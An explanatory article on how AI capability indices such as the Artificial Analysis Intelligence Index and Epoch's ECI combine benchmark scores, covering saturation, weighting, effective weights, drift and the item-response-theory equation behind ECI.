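# Methods for combining AI benchmark scores into one capability trend: cost, legibility, drift and checkability

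## Why benchmark scores are combined, and how the methods can be compared

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and developers use to compare AI models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. Nobody can follow that many scores for every new model, so several organisations compute a capability index, which is a single number for each model calculated from its results on many tasks or benchmarks. Plotted against release dates, these numbers form a trend that is meant to show how fast AI is improving. Three examples are the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AA index), the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon from the evaluation group METR. Their makers calculate them in quite different ways.

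### What a score is

FrontierMath is one example of a benchmark. It is a collection of several hundred original mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. A model receives a problem, reasons about it, can run Python code, and submits a short program that returns its answer. The score is the percentage of problems the model got right, with missing answers counted as wrong.

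A harness is the prompt, tools, limits and software that someone uses to run a model on a benchmark. The harness in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* allows a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per problem, stops any Python call after 30 seconds, and forces the model to submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens.

Details like these change scores, sometimes by a lot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a harness that rival developers cannot use, and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Smaller gaps are common. Anthropic claimed 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, while Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%,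 give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings but can't say which ones, because published scores often omit the prompt and other settings. A score therefore measures a model together with its harness, and an index reflects whatever mix of harnesses its scores came from.

### How a benchmark wears out

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, went most of the way to saturation in fourteen months.

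Professors and postdocs wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, each of which condenses several weeks of research into a question that a program can check. Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, when the best score was about 5% (量子位 [QbitAI], *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). A few days later, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or 3 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private, and zero for several other leading models. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on a corrected version of the set (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). In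 September 2026, the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for the new model, or 40 of 41 private problems. By 12 September, Astra had also solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The test changed somewhat during that climb. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, after models had begun to reach the limit. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7. Right answers to faulty problems can be marked wrong, so some of the later gain probably came from the repairs. But the repairs can't explain most of the gain. Even if every right answer to the 19 faulty problems had been marked wrong, a perfect solver would still have scored about 60% on the old set, and the best model of July 2025 scored far below that.

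It's also worth asking in what sense the tier is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues set two conditions: the top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must be close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. (If only the first holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a better kind of model might still pull ahead.) Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, $s_1 - s_5$, with the standard error of that gap:

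$$S = \exp\left(-R^2\right), \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of problems, and its square root keeps very large benchmarks from dominating. A value near 1 means that the top models' scores differ by no more than noise. OpenAI's table has five Tier 4 scores, from 97.6% down to 73.2%, and with 41 problems they give $S \approx 0.18$, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as low. The tier can therefore still separate the models behind the leader. But it can no longer track progress at the front, where a new record can add at most one problem, and a capability trend usually follows the record-setting models.

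Tier 4 is not unusual. Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older benchmarks saturated more often. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but having experts write and select them seemed to help.

### Why a long trend has to join tests

A benchmark can only distinguish between models that are neither too weak nor too strong for it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind ECI, point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. At the other end, o1 and o3 would both get very high scores on WinoGrande, an old and easy test. Because models improve quickly, a benchmark can distinguish between new models only for a short time.

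When a test that has become too easy is replaced with a harder one, most models score at or near zero on the new test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom assembled 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and asked five AI models to prove or disprove them in a form that a proof-checking program accepts. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. These results don't show how scores on the new test relate to scores on the old one, or how far apart the four models at zero are.

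Some benchmarks last longer than Tier 4 did, but a test that separated the best models of 2023 is unlikely to separate those of 2026. A trend over several years therefore has to link successive tests through models that have scores on both, which is a reason to keep old benchmarks in the data even after they stop separating the best models. According to the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index still includes WinoGrande and other old tests, and it leaves out models from before 2023 only because scores for them are sparse.

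Methods for combining benchmark scores start with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. It is a coarser version of what *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) calls a response matrix, in which each column is a single question and each cell holds a 1 or a 0. In practice, most of the table is empty, unlike the full matrices in textbook examples. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but scores for only 1,324 of the 6,802 cells. About four in five cells were empty, even after they had dropped every model with three scores or fewer.

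Some scores are missing because testers see little point in running a new model on a test it would ace, or an old model on a test it would fail completely. Others are missing because developers choose which results to publish and never release some of their models. Averaging each model's available scores would therefore be misleading, since a model with scores only on easy tests would look strong.

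### Three decisions and five families of method

Turning such a table into one number per model requires deciding which tests to include, how to put their scores on a common scale, and how to combine them.

Which model ranks first can depend on which tests are combined. Lee splits ECI by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra leads the full index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and has the highest mathematics score, 170. On software engineering tests alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. In OpenAI's own launch table, Astra ranks fourth of six models on version 4.1.1 of the AA index, with 61.2 against 65.7 for Fable 5.1.

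Two columns from the same table show the problem of scale. On GPQA Diamond the six models lie within 3.4 points of each other, while on Tier 4 the five that have scores are spread over 24.4 points. A plain average of the two columns therefore mostly reflects the Tier 4 ranking. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 94.6% on GPQA Diamond and 83.0% on Tier 4, while Fable 5.1 scores 93.7% and 87.8%. The average puts Fable 5.1 ahead by about two points, but counting wins gives a tie because each model leads on one benchmark. Neither result is a mistake, but the average treats a point on one test as worth a point on the other, and counting wins ignores the size of the gap.

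Five families of method make these decisions differently:

- A weighted composite, such as the AA index, averages benchmark scores with weights that its makers choose.
- A latent-trait model, such as ECI, infers from the scores an unobserved capability for each model and a difficulty for each test, using item response theory, the branch of educational testing that Epoch AI describes as a way to compare students who sat different exams.
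- Head-to-head ratings, such as the Elo ratings of chess players, turn the results of many contests between pairs of models into one number for each.
- Rankings, such as mean win rate, record the share of other models that a model beats on each benchmark and average those shares.
- A time horizon expresses capability as the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

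### Ranking, level and rate

People want different things from an index. Someone choosing a model needs only a ranking of current models. Someone writing policy may want the level of capability, meaning what the best systems can do now. A forecaster wants the rate of progress, which has the strictest requirements for the scale, because one unit must represent the same amount of improvement at the bottom as at the top, and from one year to the next.

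A method can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Mean win rate gives a usable ranking, but it can't show the rate of progress if every model in a pool has a score on every test, because the win rates then average one half (ties aside) however good the models become. A method can also measure progress well but rank the best models poorly. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, while the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of each other. An error of 0.1 in each model's estimate would make the order of those ten unreliable but barely change a slope measured over several years.

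Measuring a rate of progress requires a scale with even spacing, and it is disputed whether any existing scale has it. *General capability*, an essay on the missing y-axis in charts of AI progress, makes the sceptical case. Someone who answers six questions out of ten correctly is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who answers four. A given Elo difference has a fixed meaning only as a chance of winning. The spacing of ECI scores, like that of IQ scores, follows from the assumptions of the statistical model. These are good reasons not to read acceleration or slowdown straight off a chart, but they don't affect rankings.

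### Four criteria

Cost is the money and labour that each additional model or test adds to the upkeep of an index. Adding a model costs the number of tasks times the number of attempts per task times the price of an attempt, plus staff time. Adamczewski and Bloom set a budget of $300 per problem, so running one model on their 68 problems can cost up to $20,400. Adding a test means paying to write and check its tasks, then to run enough already-scored models on it to link it to the other tests. An index built on existing scores avoids nearly all of these costs, and Ho and colleagues report that fitting their statistical model takes several seconds at most. However, such an index depends on other people continuing to pay for the scores.

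Legibility is how much a non-specialist can correctly infer from the published number. One way to assess it is to take two published values and ask what a careful reader could conclude about which model is better, by how much, and what the better one can do. Epoch AI concedes that an ECI value "is an abstract number" on its own, and supplies curves that convert it into expected benchmark scores. A score that looks clear can also lead readers to a wrong conclusion. From Astra's 97.6% on research-level mathematics, a reader could easily conclude that there is little mathematics it can't do, but it scored 3% on the Erdős problems.

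Drift is a change in a model's published value, or in the trend, that was not caused by a change in the models. A model's value has drifted if it differs between two editions of the index even though nobody has retrained the model. The trend has drifted if fitting the same set of models in both editions gives different slopes. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, one in the grading and one in the wording, and adjusted the scores of several models that had not changed. This kind of drift makes the scores more accurate, but someone who compares an old score for one model with a new score for another could mistake the correction for progress.

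Checkability is how far an outsider can reproduce the number, and with what data, access and effort. Reproducing benchmark scores is usually much harder than recomputing an index from published ones. Epoch AI offers its benchmark data for download under an open licence, along with code for most of the tests it runs, so anyone who knows some statistics can recompute an index. FrontierMath scores are hard for outsiders to reproduce because Epoch AI withholds nearly all of the problems to keep them out of training data. For the original set, it published full records of models' work on only ten questions. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. Only Epoch AI could compare how models did on those 28 and on the 20 it had held back from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the 28 and 55% on the 20, which is the reverse of what one would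 expect if access had helped.

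## Weighted composites: choosing tests and weights by hand

A weighted composite is the easiest kind of capability index to calculate. Its makers choose a set of tests, put the scores on a common scale (a step called normalisation), give each test a weight, and add up the weighted scores:

$$I = \sum_{j} w_j x_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Here $x_j$ is a model's normalised score on test $j$, from 0 to 100, and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. The index is a weighted average of the scores, so it also lies between 0 and 100. The index's makers use their judgement to select the tests, normalise the scores and set the weights, although usually only the weights get much attention.

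The standard guide to building such indices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. It is mainly for people who compare countries on things like competitiveness or environmental performance, but much of its advice applies to AI models too.

### What goes into the AA index

The AA index combines nine evaluations, which the company Artificial Analysis runs itself. In version 5.0.1, current in late November 2026, they fall into four categories, each weighted 25%.

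| Category | Evaluation | What a model has to do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce files for multi-week business projects | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated business apps | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | Answer professional questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software well enough for a maintainer to accept the change | 132 | 15% |
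| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete software tasks through a command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research workflows through a command line | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions without guessing | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer difficult academic questions | 1,000 | 10% |

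AA-Omniscience contributes two scores, accuracy with a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate with a weight of 5%. The non-hallucination rate is higher for models that decline to answer instead of answering wrongly.

Most of the evaluations produce percentages, which need no conversion. If a model gains ten percentage points on a test weighted 15%, its index value rises by 1.5 points. AA-Briefcase is different because it produces an Elo rating, mostly from AI judges who compare pairs of submissions. Artificial Analysis converts the rating like this:

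$$x = 100 \times \mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}\right)$$

The clamp turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. Between these limits, an extra 100 Elo points raise $x$ by 5 and the index by 0.75. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5.0 in October, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest AA-Briefcase rating, 1812. That rating converts to an $x$ of 65.6 and contributes 9.8 of the 15 index points available from this test.

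Raschka (2026) lists AA scores in an online gallery of model architectures, with enough figures to check a model's total. In his snapshot of 2 November, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. The average of the four is 26.05, and the official index value was 26.0. The two don't always agree this closely. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index, while the rating on the model's page can keep changing.

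The weights per test also imply very uneven weights per task. Solving one more of the 40 CritPt physics problems on every attempt adds 0.25 index points, which is 25 times the 0.01 points added by answering one more of HLE-Diamond's academic questions correctly.

### How selection and scaling change the weights

The choice of questions affects the gap between models' scores. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, Artificial Analysis reports 72% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If both can also solve the other 30, which seems likely, their scores on the full set would be 84% and about 78%. Dropping the easy problems would then have widened the gap from 6 points to 11. This would have the same effect on the difference between the two models' index scores as keeping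 all 70 problems and raising CritPt's weight from 10% to 17.5%.

Scoring rules can have a similar effect. An answer on GDP.pdf counts only if it meets every criterion for its task, and there are about 13 criteria per task. Suppose a model meets each criterion with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It would then pass about 26% of tasks. At 95% per criterion it would pass 52%. Artificial Analysis also publishes the average share of criteria met, and on that measure the same improvement would be five points instead of 26. With the test's weight of 5%, the improvement is worth 1.3 index points under the strict rule and 0.25 under the lenient one. (Real criteria aren't independent, so the true difference is probably smaller.)

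The range chosen for the Elo conversion works in the same way. If Artificial Analysis had used a range of 1,000 points instead of 2,000, each Elo point within the range would count twice as much, even though AA-Briefcase's listed weight would still be 15%. The zero point also matters, because a model that declined every one of the 3,000 AA-Omniscience questions would still get 5 index points for never hallucinating, despite an accuracy of zero.

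### Nominal and effective weights

A test's nominal weight is the one the composite's makers publish. Its effective weight is the share of the differences between models' composite scores that the test accounts for. The two can differ greatly, because a test on which all models score about the same has little effect on their ranking, whatever its nominal weight.

FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science both have a nominal weight of 15%. Artificial Analysis gives these results for Claude Opus 5.5, which led the index in October with 58, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had 32 and was joint first among models whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone could download:

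| | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gap | Contribution to the index gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 28% | 18 | 2.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 13% | 46 | 6.9 |
| Whole index | 58 | 32 | 26 | 26 |

Terminal-Bench-Science accounts for about a quarter of the distance between the two models, and FrontierCode for about a tenth. For a whole group of models, the effective weight of test $j$ is

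$$e_j = \frac{w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, I)}{\mathrm{Var}(I)}$$

where the variance $\mathrm{Var}(I)$ measures how widely the models' index values spread, and the covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, I)$ measures how closely scores on the test move together with the index. The effective weights add up to one. A test gets a large effective weight if its scores vary a lot and if the models that do well on it also do well overall.

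Effective weights depend on which models are in the group. The same two tests cancel out between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, since each model leads one of them by four points. Effective weights also change over time, even when the nominal weights stay fixed. At a weight of 10%, the 3.4-point spread on GPQA Diamond in OpenAI's launch table would contribute only a third of a point to the index. Artificial Analysis removed that test in September 2026.

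One remedy is to divide each test's scores by their standard deviation, so that every test has the same spread. In *llm benchmarks*, Vyas does something similar when he adds ECI to his own composite. ECI values aren't percentages, so he rescales them to match the mean and standard deviation of the other components. But standardising makes a model's value depend on which other models are in the pool, so that value can change when someone adds a weak one. It also magnifies noise on saturated tests. If the scores in OpenAI's table were standardised, one point on GPQA Diamond would count about seven times as much as one point on FrontierMath Tier 4. Fixed scales like those of the AA index avoid both problems, but each test's effective weight then depends on how widely its scores happen to spread.

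### Compensation between tests

The weights in a weighted average determine how many points on one test make up for a point lost on another. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10% and GDP.pdf 5%, so one extra point on HLE-Diamond makes up for losing two on GDP.pdf. The OECD handbook makes the same point about additive indices in general, and adds that people tend to misread the weights as degrees of importance.

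For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 67%, but only 25.5% on FrontierCode, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. FrontierCode makes up 60% of the Coding category and Terminal-Bench 40%, so Kimi's coding score is $0.6 \times 25.5 + 0.4 \times 67 = 42.1$. A model with 42% on both tests would get almost the same score, though it would be rather different to work with.

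A geometric mean limits this kind of compensation. It multiplies the scores together, using the weights as exponents:

$$G = \prod_j x_j^{\,w_j}$$

Kimi's coding score would then be $25.5^{0.6} \times 67^{0.4} \approx 37.5$, while the even model would keep its 42. In the handbook's more extreme example, a country with the values 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators has the same arithmetic mean as a country with 6 on all four, but their geometric means are about 2.1 and 6. The handbook adds that geometric averaging gives countries more reason to work on their weakest areas, and the same would presumably hold for AI developers who care about their ranking.

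However, geometric means are too sensitive to scores near zero, which many models get on hard tests. If Mistral Large 4's Science score fell from 13.0 to 0, its arithmetic average over the four categories would drop from about 26 to 23, but its geometric mean would drop from about 24 to zero, whatever its other scores. A rise from 1% to 2% would also count as much as a rise from 30% to 60%. Most of the downloadable models that Artificial Analysis tested score under 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where each task is worth 1.4 percentage points, so luck on a task or two could noticeably change their geometric means.

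A weighted composite lets a high score on one test offset a low score on another. Whether that is a fault depends on how people use the models. Someone who can choose a different model for each job loses little from one model's weak spots. But if a project needs several skills at once, excelling at one doesn't help much when the model fails at another.

### Overlapping tests

Including two tests of the same skill in an equally weighted index counts that skill twice. Suppose an index has one coding test and one writing test, weighted equally. Model A scores 80 on coding and 50 on writing, and model B scores 60 and 80, so B leads by 70 to 65. If a second coding test is added and both models get the same scores on it as on the first, A leads by 70 to 66.7, even though the new test added no information about either model.

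Fixed category weights protect the AA index from this to some extent, since an extra coding test would have to share the 25% for Coding. But they protect it less if tests in different categories measure the same skill. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue of its tests, labels Terminal-Bench-Science "Coding" as well as "Science", and gives both it and FrontierCode the labels for tool use, reasoning and instruction following. Terminal-Bench-Science also uses the same harness as Terminal-Bench 4.0. If all three tests reward skill at writing and running code over many steps, that skill influences 40% of the index.

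They don't measure exactly the same thing, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scores only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with Astra's 63%. Some overlap is also useful, because small tests are noisy. For a model that scores around 60% on 70 tasks, the standard error is between three and six points, depending on how often repeated attempts at the same task agree. Including a related test helps average out this noise. The handbook also allows for some overlap. Because measures of one underlying thing nearly always correlate somewhat, it advises index makers to set a threshold above which they treat correlation as double counting.

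### Where weights can come from

Even with equal weights, the makers have to choose what to weight equally, and that choice affects the result. The AA index weights its four categories equally, at 25% each. If it weighted its nine evaluations equally instead, Knowledge Work would rise to 33% because it contains three of them, and the other categories would fall to 22% each. The handbook also warns about this effect. Equal weighting is still reasonable when nobody has good grounds for other weights, and it is easy to explain.

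Weights can also be based on expert judgement. In one method from the handbook, each expert distributes 100 points among the indicators, and the composite's makers average the results. The AA index relies on the judgement of its own makers, who explain some of their choices. In June 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis shifted weight between categories to emphasise tasks in which models act as agents. But that aim is too general to determine whether a particular test should have a weight of 10% or 15%.

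Weights can also be based on economic value. The Vals AI Index, as Vyas describes it, weights industries by their contribution to US GDP, with about \$2 trillion for finance and \$360 billion for law. If the weights are proportional, a point on the finance tests counts about five and a half times as much as a point on the law tests. This rule leaves less to personal judgment, but an industry's size doesn't measure how much value a better model would add to it, and a few finance benchmarks may cover only a small part of what people in finance do.

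Statistical methods such as principal component analysis derive weights from the correlations between tests. They can correct for overlap, but according to the handbook, these weights don't reflect how important each test is. A trivial test can still correlate strongly with the others.

All of these approaches treat an index as a measurement. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat it as an incentive, arguing that AI developers put effort into whatever raises their scores. That is plausible for the AA index, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes as a scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite.

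Their paper adapts a principal–agent model, a tool from economics in which one party sets a reward and another decides how hard to work for it. The designer of a benchmark publishes a vector of weights $v$, with one weight per test question. A lab then divides its effort $a$ among activities such as pretraining (the first, general stage of training) and later fine-tuning. Its results are $y = Aa + \varepsilon$, where the matrix $A$ describes how much each activity improves each result, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with covariance $\Sigma$. Effort costs the lab $\tfrac{1}{2}a^\top C a$, where $C$ sets the cost of each activity, and the lab dislikes risk to a degree $r$. It therefore maximises

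$$v^\top A a - \tfrac{1}{2}a^\top C a - \tfrac{r}{2} v^\top \Sigma v$$

and the best choice is $a^\star = C^{-1}A^\top v$. The designer anticipates this response. If $w$ stands for how much society values each result, and $M = AC^{-1}A^\top$ for how easily effort improves the results, the weights that produce the greatest net benefit are

$$v^\star = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1} M w$$

With a single question, the formula becomes $v^\star = \dfrac{x}{x + rs}\,w$, where $x$ is how easily the lab can improve the result and $s$ is the noise. If $x = 1$ and $rs = 0.25$, the weight should be 80% of the question's social value. If the noise is four times as large, the weight should be 50%. So a question deserves more weight if it tests something valuable, if labs can improve on it easily, and if the result depends little on luck.

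Haupt and colleagues then estimated these quantities for OLMES, a collection of established question sets. They based social value on a survey asking 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to automate or help with, and used a language model to match each test question to types of work. They estimated improvability from how scores changed across versions of a 4-billion-parameter model with different amounts of training. They estimated noise from how much results varied across eight training runs of a much smaller model, each from a different random starting point.

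Mathematics questions did poorly on social value. In a set of 317 questions, each of the 52 mathematics questions scored lower than at least one general-knowledge question on both workers' wish for automation and their wish for help. For half of the questions, the cheapest way to improve performance was supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples). For 14% it was more pretraining, at a median cost 29 times as high. Equal weights would therefore encourage labs to work on whatever fine-tuning can improve. Some tests were also noisier than others. After an adjustment for difficulty, HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test with deliberately tempting wrong answers, was still about three times as noisy as the general-knowledge test MMLU.

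These results rank test questions rather than AI models. Haupt and colleagues leave calculating a single set of optimal weights to future work, so their audit doesn't show how much a leaderboard would change under the new rule. The models were also very small by current standards, and the paper acknowledges that workers' wishes leave out consumers, scientific users, safety and long-run innovation. If scientific progress were the goal, mathematics might well rank first.

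Using such weights to track progress also biases the trend. An index that gives more weight to whatever labs can improve easily will tend to rise faster than one that doesn't, even when both cover the same models. That may be fine for an incentive scheme.

### Are hand-set weights arbitrary?

The argument for setting weights by hand is that it shows readers what the makers value. Anyone can see that the AA index gives knowledge work a weight of 25% and physics problems 10%. Artificial Analysis lists transparency among its principles, and calls the index "a helpful synthesis" that may not suit every use. A reader who cares only about coding can ignore the total and weight the published test scores differently. The handbook partly supports the argument for hand-set weights, because it describes weights as value judgements whichever method produces them, so a statistical procedure wouldn't remove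 the judgement.

Critics can answer that publishing a weight doesn't justify it. It's hard to see what would show that AA-Briefcase deserves three times the weight of GDP.pdf, rather than twice or four times. Publishing the weights also reveals less than it seems to, because they are nominal. A reader who sees 15% beside both FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science will probably assume that they matter equally, but in the comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash their effective weights differed by a factor of about two and a half. Publishing effective weights for the current models beside the nominal ones would fix much of this problem.

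The arbitrary choice of weights matters more when models score close together. If one model beats another on every test, it wins under any set of positive weights. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced category weights of 34% for agents (now Knowledge Work), 24% each for coding and science, and 18% for general tests. Under those weights, Mistral Large 4's category scores would combine to 27.2 instead of 26.05. A shift of about one point hardly matters when comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are 26 points apart.

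The choice of weights can decide the order of the top models. In October Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, though with rounding the true lead could have been anything up to two points. Moving HLE-Diamond's 10% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would have shifted the gap by 0.8 points in Astra's favour, which may or may not have reversed the order. The leading models were still close in late November. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led at its maximum effort setting but tied with its rivals at 62 one setting lower.

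To address this uncertainty, the handbook recommends recalculating an index under many defensible combinations of weights, scales and averaging rules, and reporting each country's range of ranks. Doing this for AI models would cost almost nothing once the test scores exist, and it would show which differences in rank depend on the index makers' choices.

A hand-weighted index is harder to use for tracking long trends because its makers keep replacing tests as models improve. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for comparing models from different years. IT之家 reports that the new index's design draws on the method behind ECI.

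## Latent-trait models: inferring capability and difficulty together

A latent-trait model such as ECI estimates the capabilities of AI models and the difficulties of tests together, by fitting both to one table of scores, so nobody has to decide beforehand how much a hard test should count. ECI combined 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### The equation

Let $C_m$ be the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$, both on the same scale. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score rises roughly linearly with its capability, but levels off smoothly near 0% if the benchmark is far too hard for it and near 100% if it is far too easy. This gives an S-shaped curve.

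One way to arrive at such a curve is through odds. If $p$ is the expected score as a fraction, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and their logarithm can take any value, positive or negative. Suppose this logarithm grows in proportion to the gap between capability and difficulty:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the ECI equation:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha_b[C_m - D_b]\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b[C_m - D_b]}}$$

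The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model's expected score is 50%, because the exponent is zero when capability equals difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how fast the expected score changes around that point. Each extra point of capability multiplies the odds by $e^{\alpha_b}$.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles:

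| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the equation. At a score of 80% the odds are 4, so $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b) = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$. At 20% the odds are one quarter, and the same expression equals $-1.386$. The distance between the two capabilities is therefore

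$$C_{80\%} - C_{20\%} = \frac{2\ln 4}{\alpha_b} \approx \frac{2.77}{\alpha_b}$$

which is 34.7 points for WeirdML and 13.2 for ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models near its difficulty well and all other models badly. At ECI 165 the expected score on ARC-AGI is already 98%, while on WeirdML it is 83%. According to Ho and colleagues, the slope reflects how much the tasks within a benchmark differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a narrow range of capability.

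The curve runs from 0 to 100%, which doesn't suit every test. Random guessing on a four-option test gets about 25%, and errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge both problems but keep the simple curve.

An invented example shows how the equation links tests. Suppose an old test and a new test both have a slope of 0.1. An early model scores 50% on the old test, a late model scores 50% on the new test, and neither has taken the other's test. A third model scores 80% on the old test and 20% on the new one. Its capability is then 13.9 points above the old test's difficulty and 13.9 points below the new test's. So the new test is 27.7 points harder, and the late model is 27.7 points more capable than the early one. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the fit needs many models with scores on several tests, and it can only approximate those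 scores where they are inconsistent.

Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest tests. If nearly every model scores close to zero on a test, almost all the data lie on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

### Why the scale needs anchors

Capability and difficulty enter the equation only through the product $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$. The predicted scores therefore stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope $\alpha_b$. The data can't determine where zero lies or how large a unit is, so the modeler has to set both by convention.

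Ho and colleagues fix them with a benchmark. They give WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. ECI uses two models as anchors instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other capability then follows from

$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \cdot \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

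Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.97 for the October version. One of their units would therefore equal about 24 ECI points if the June version is the anchor, or about 29 if the October version is.

The scale's zero is arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than a model at 130. Only differences between scores can be interpreted, and only relative to the anchors. For example, a lead of 10 points is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The anchors have no uncertainty of their own, so the interval around any other model's score describes its position relative to them.

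### Two ways to fit the equation

The 2025 paper fits the equation by least squares. In November 2026, Barry replaced this with a Bayesian fit (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026) to better justify the uncertainty estimates and to allow direct comparisons between models. The equation is the same, but every step of the fitting differs.

Ho and colleagues included a model only if it had scores on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalisation, because a score close to either end gives little information about a model's capability. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those outside this range.

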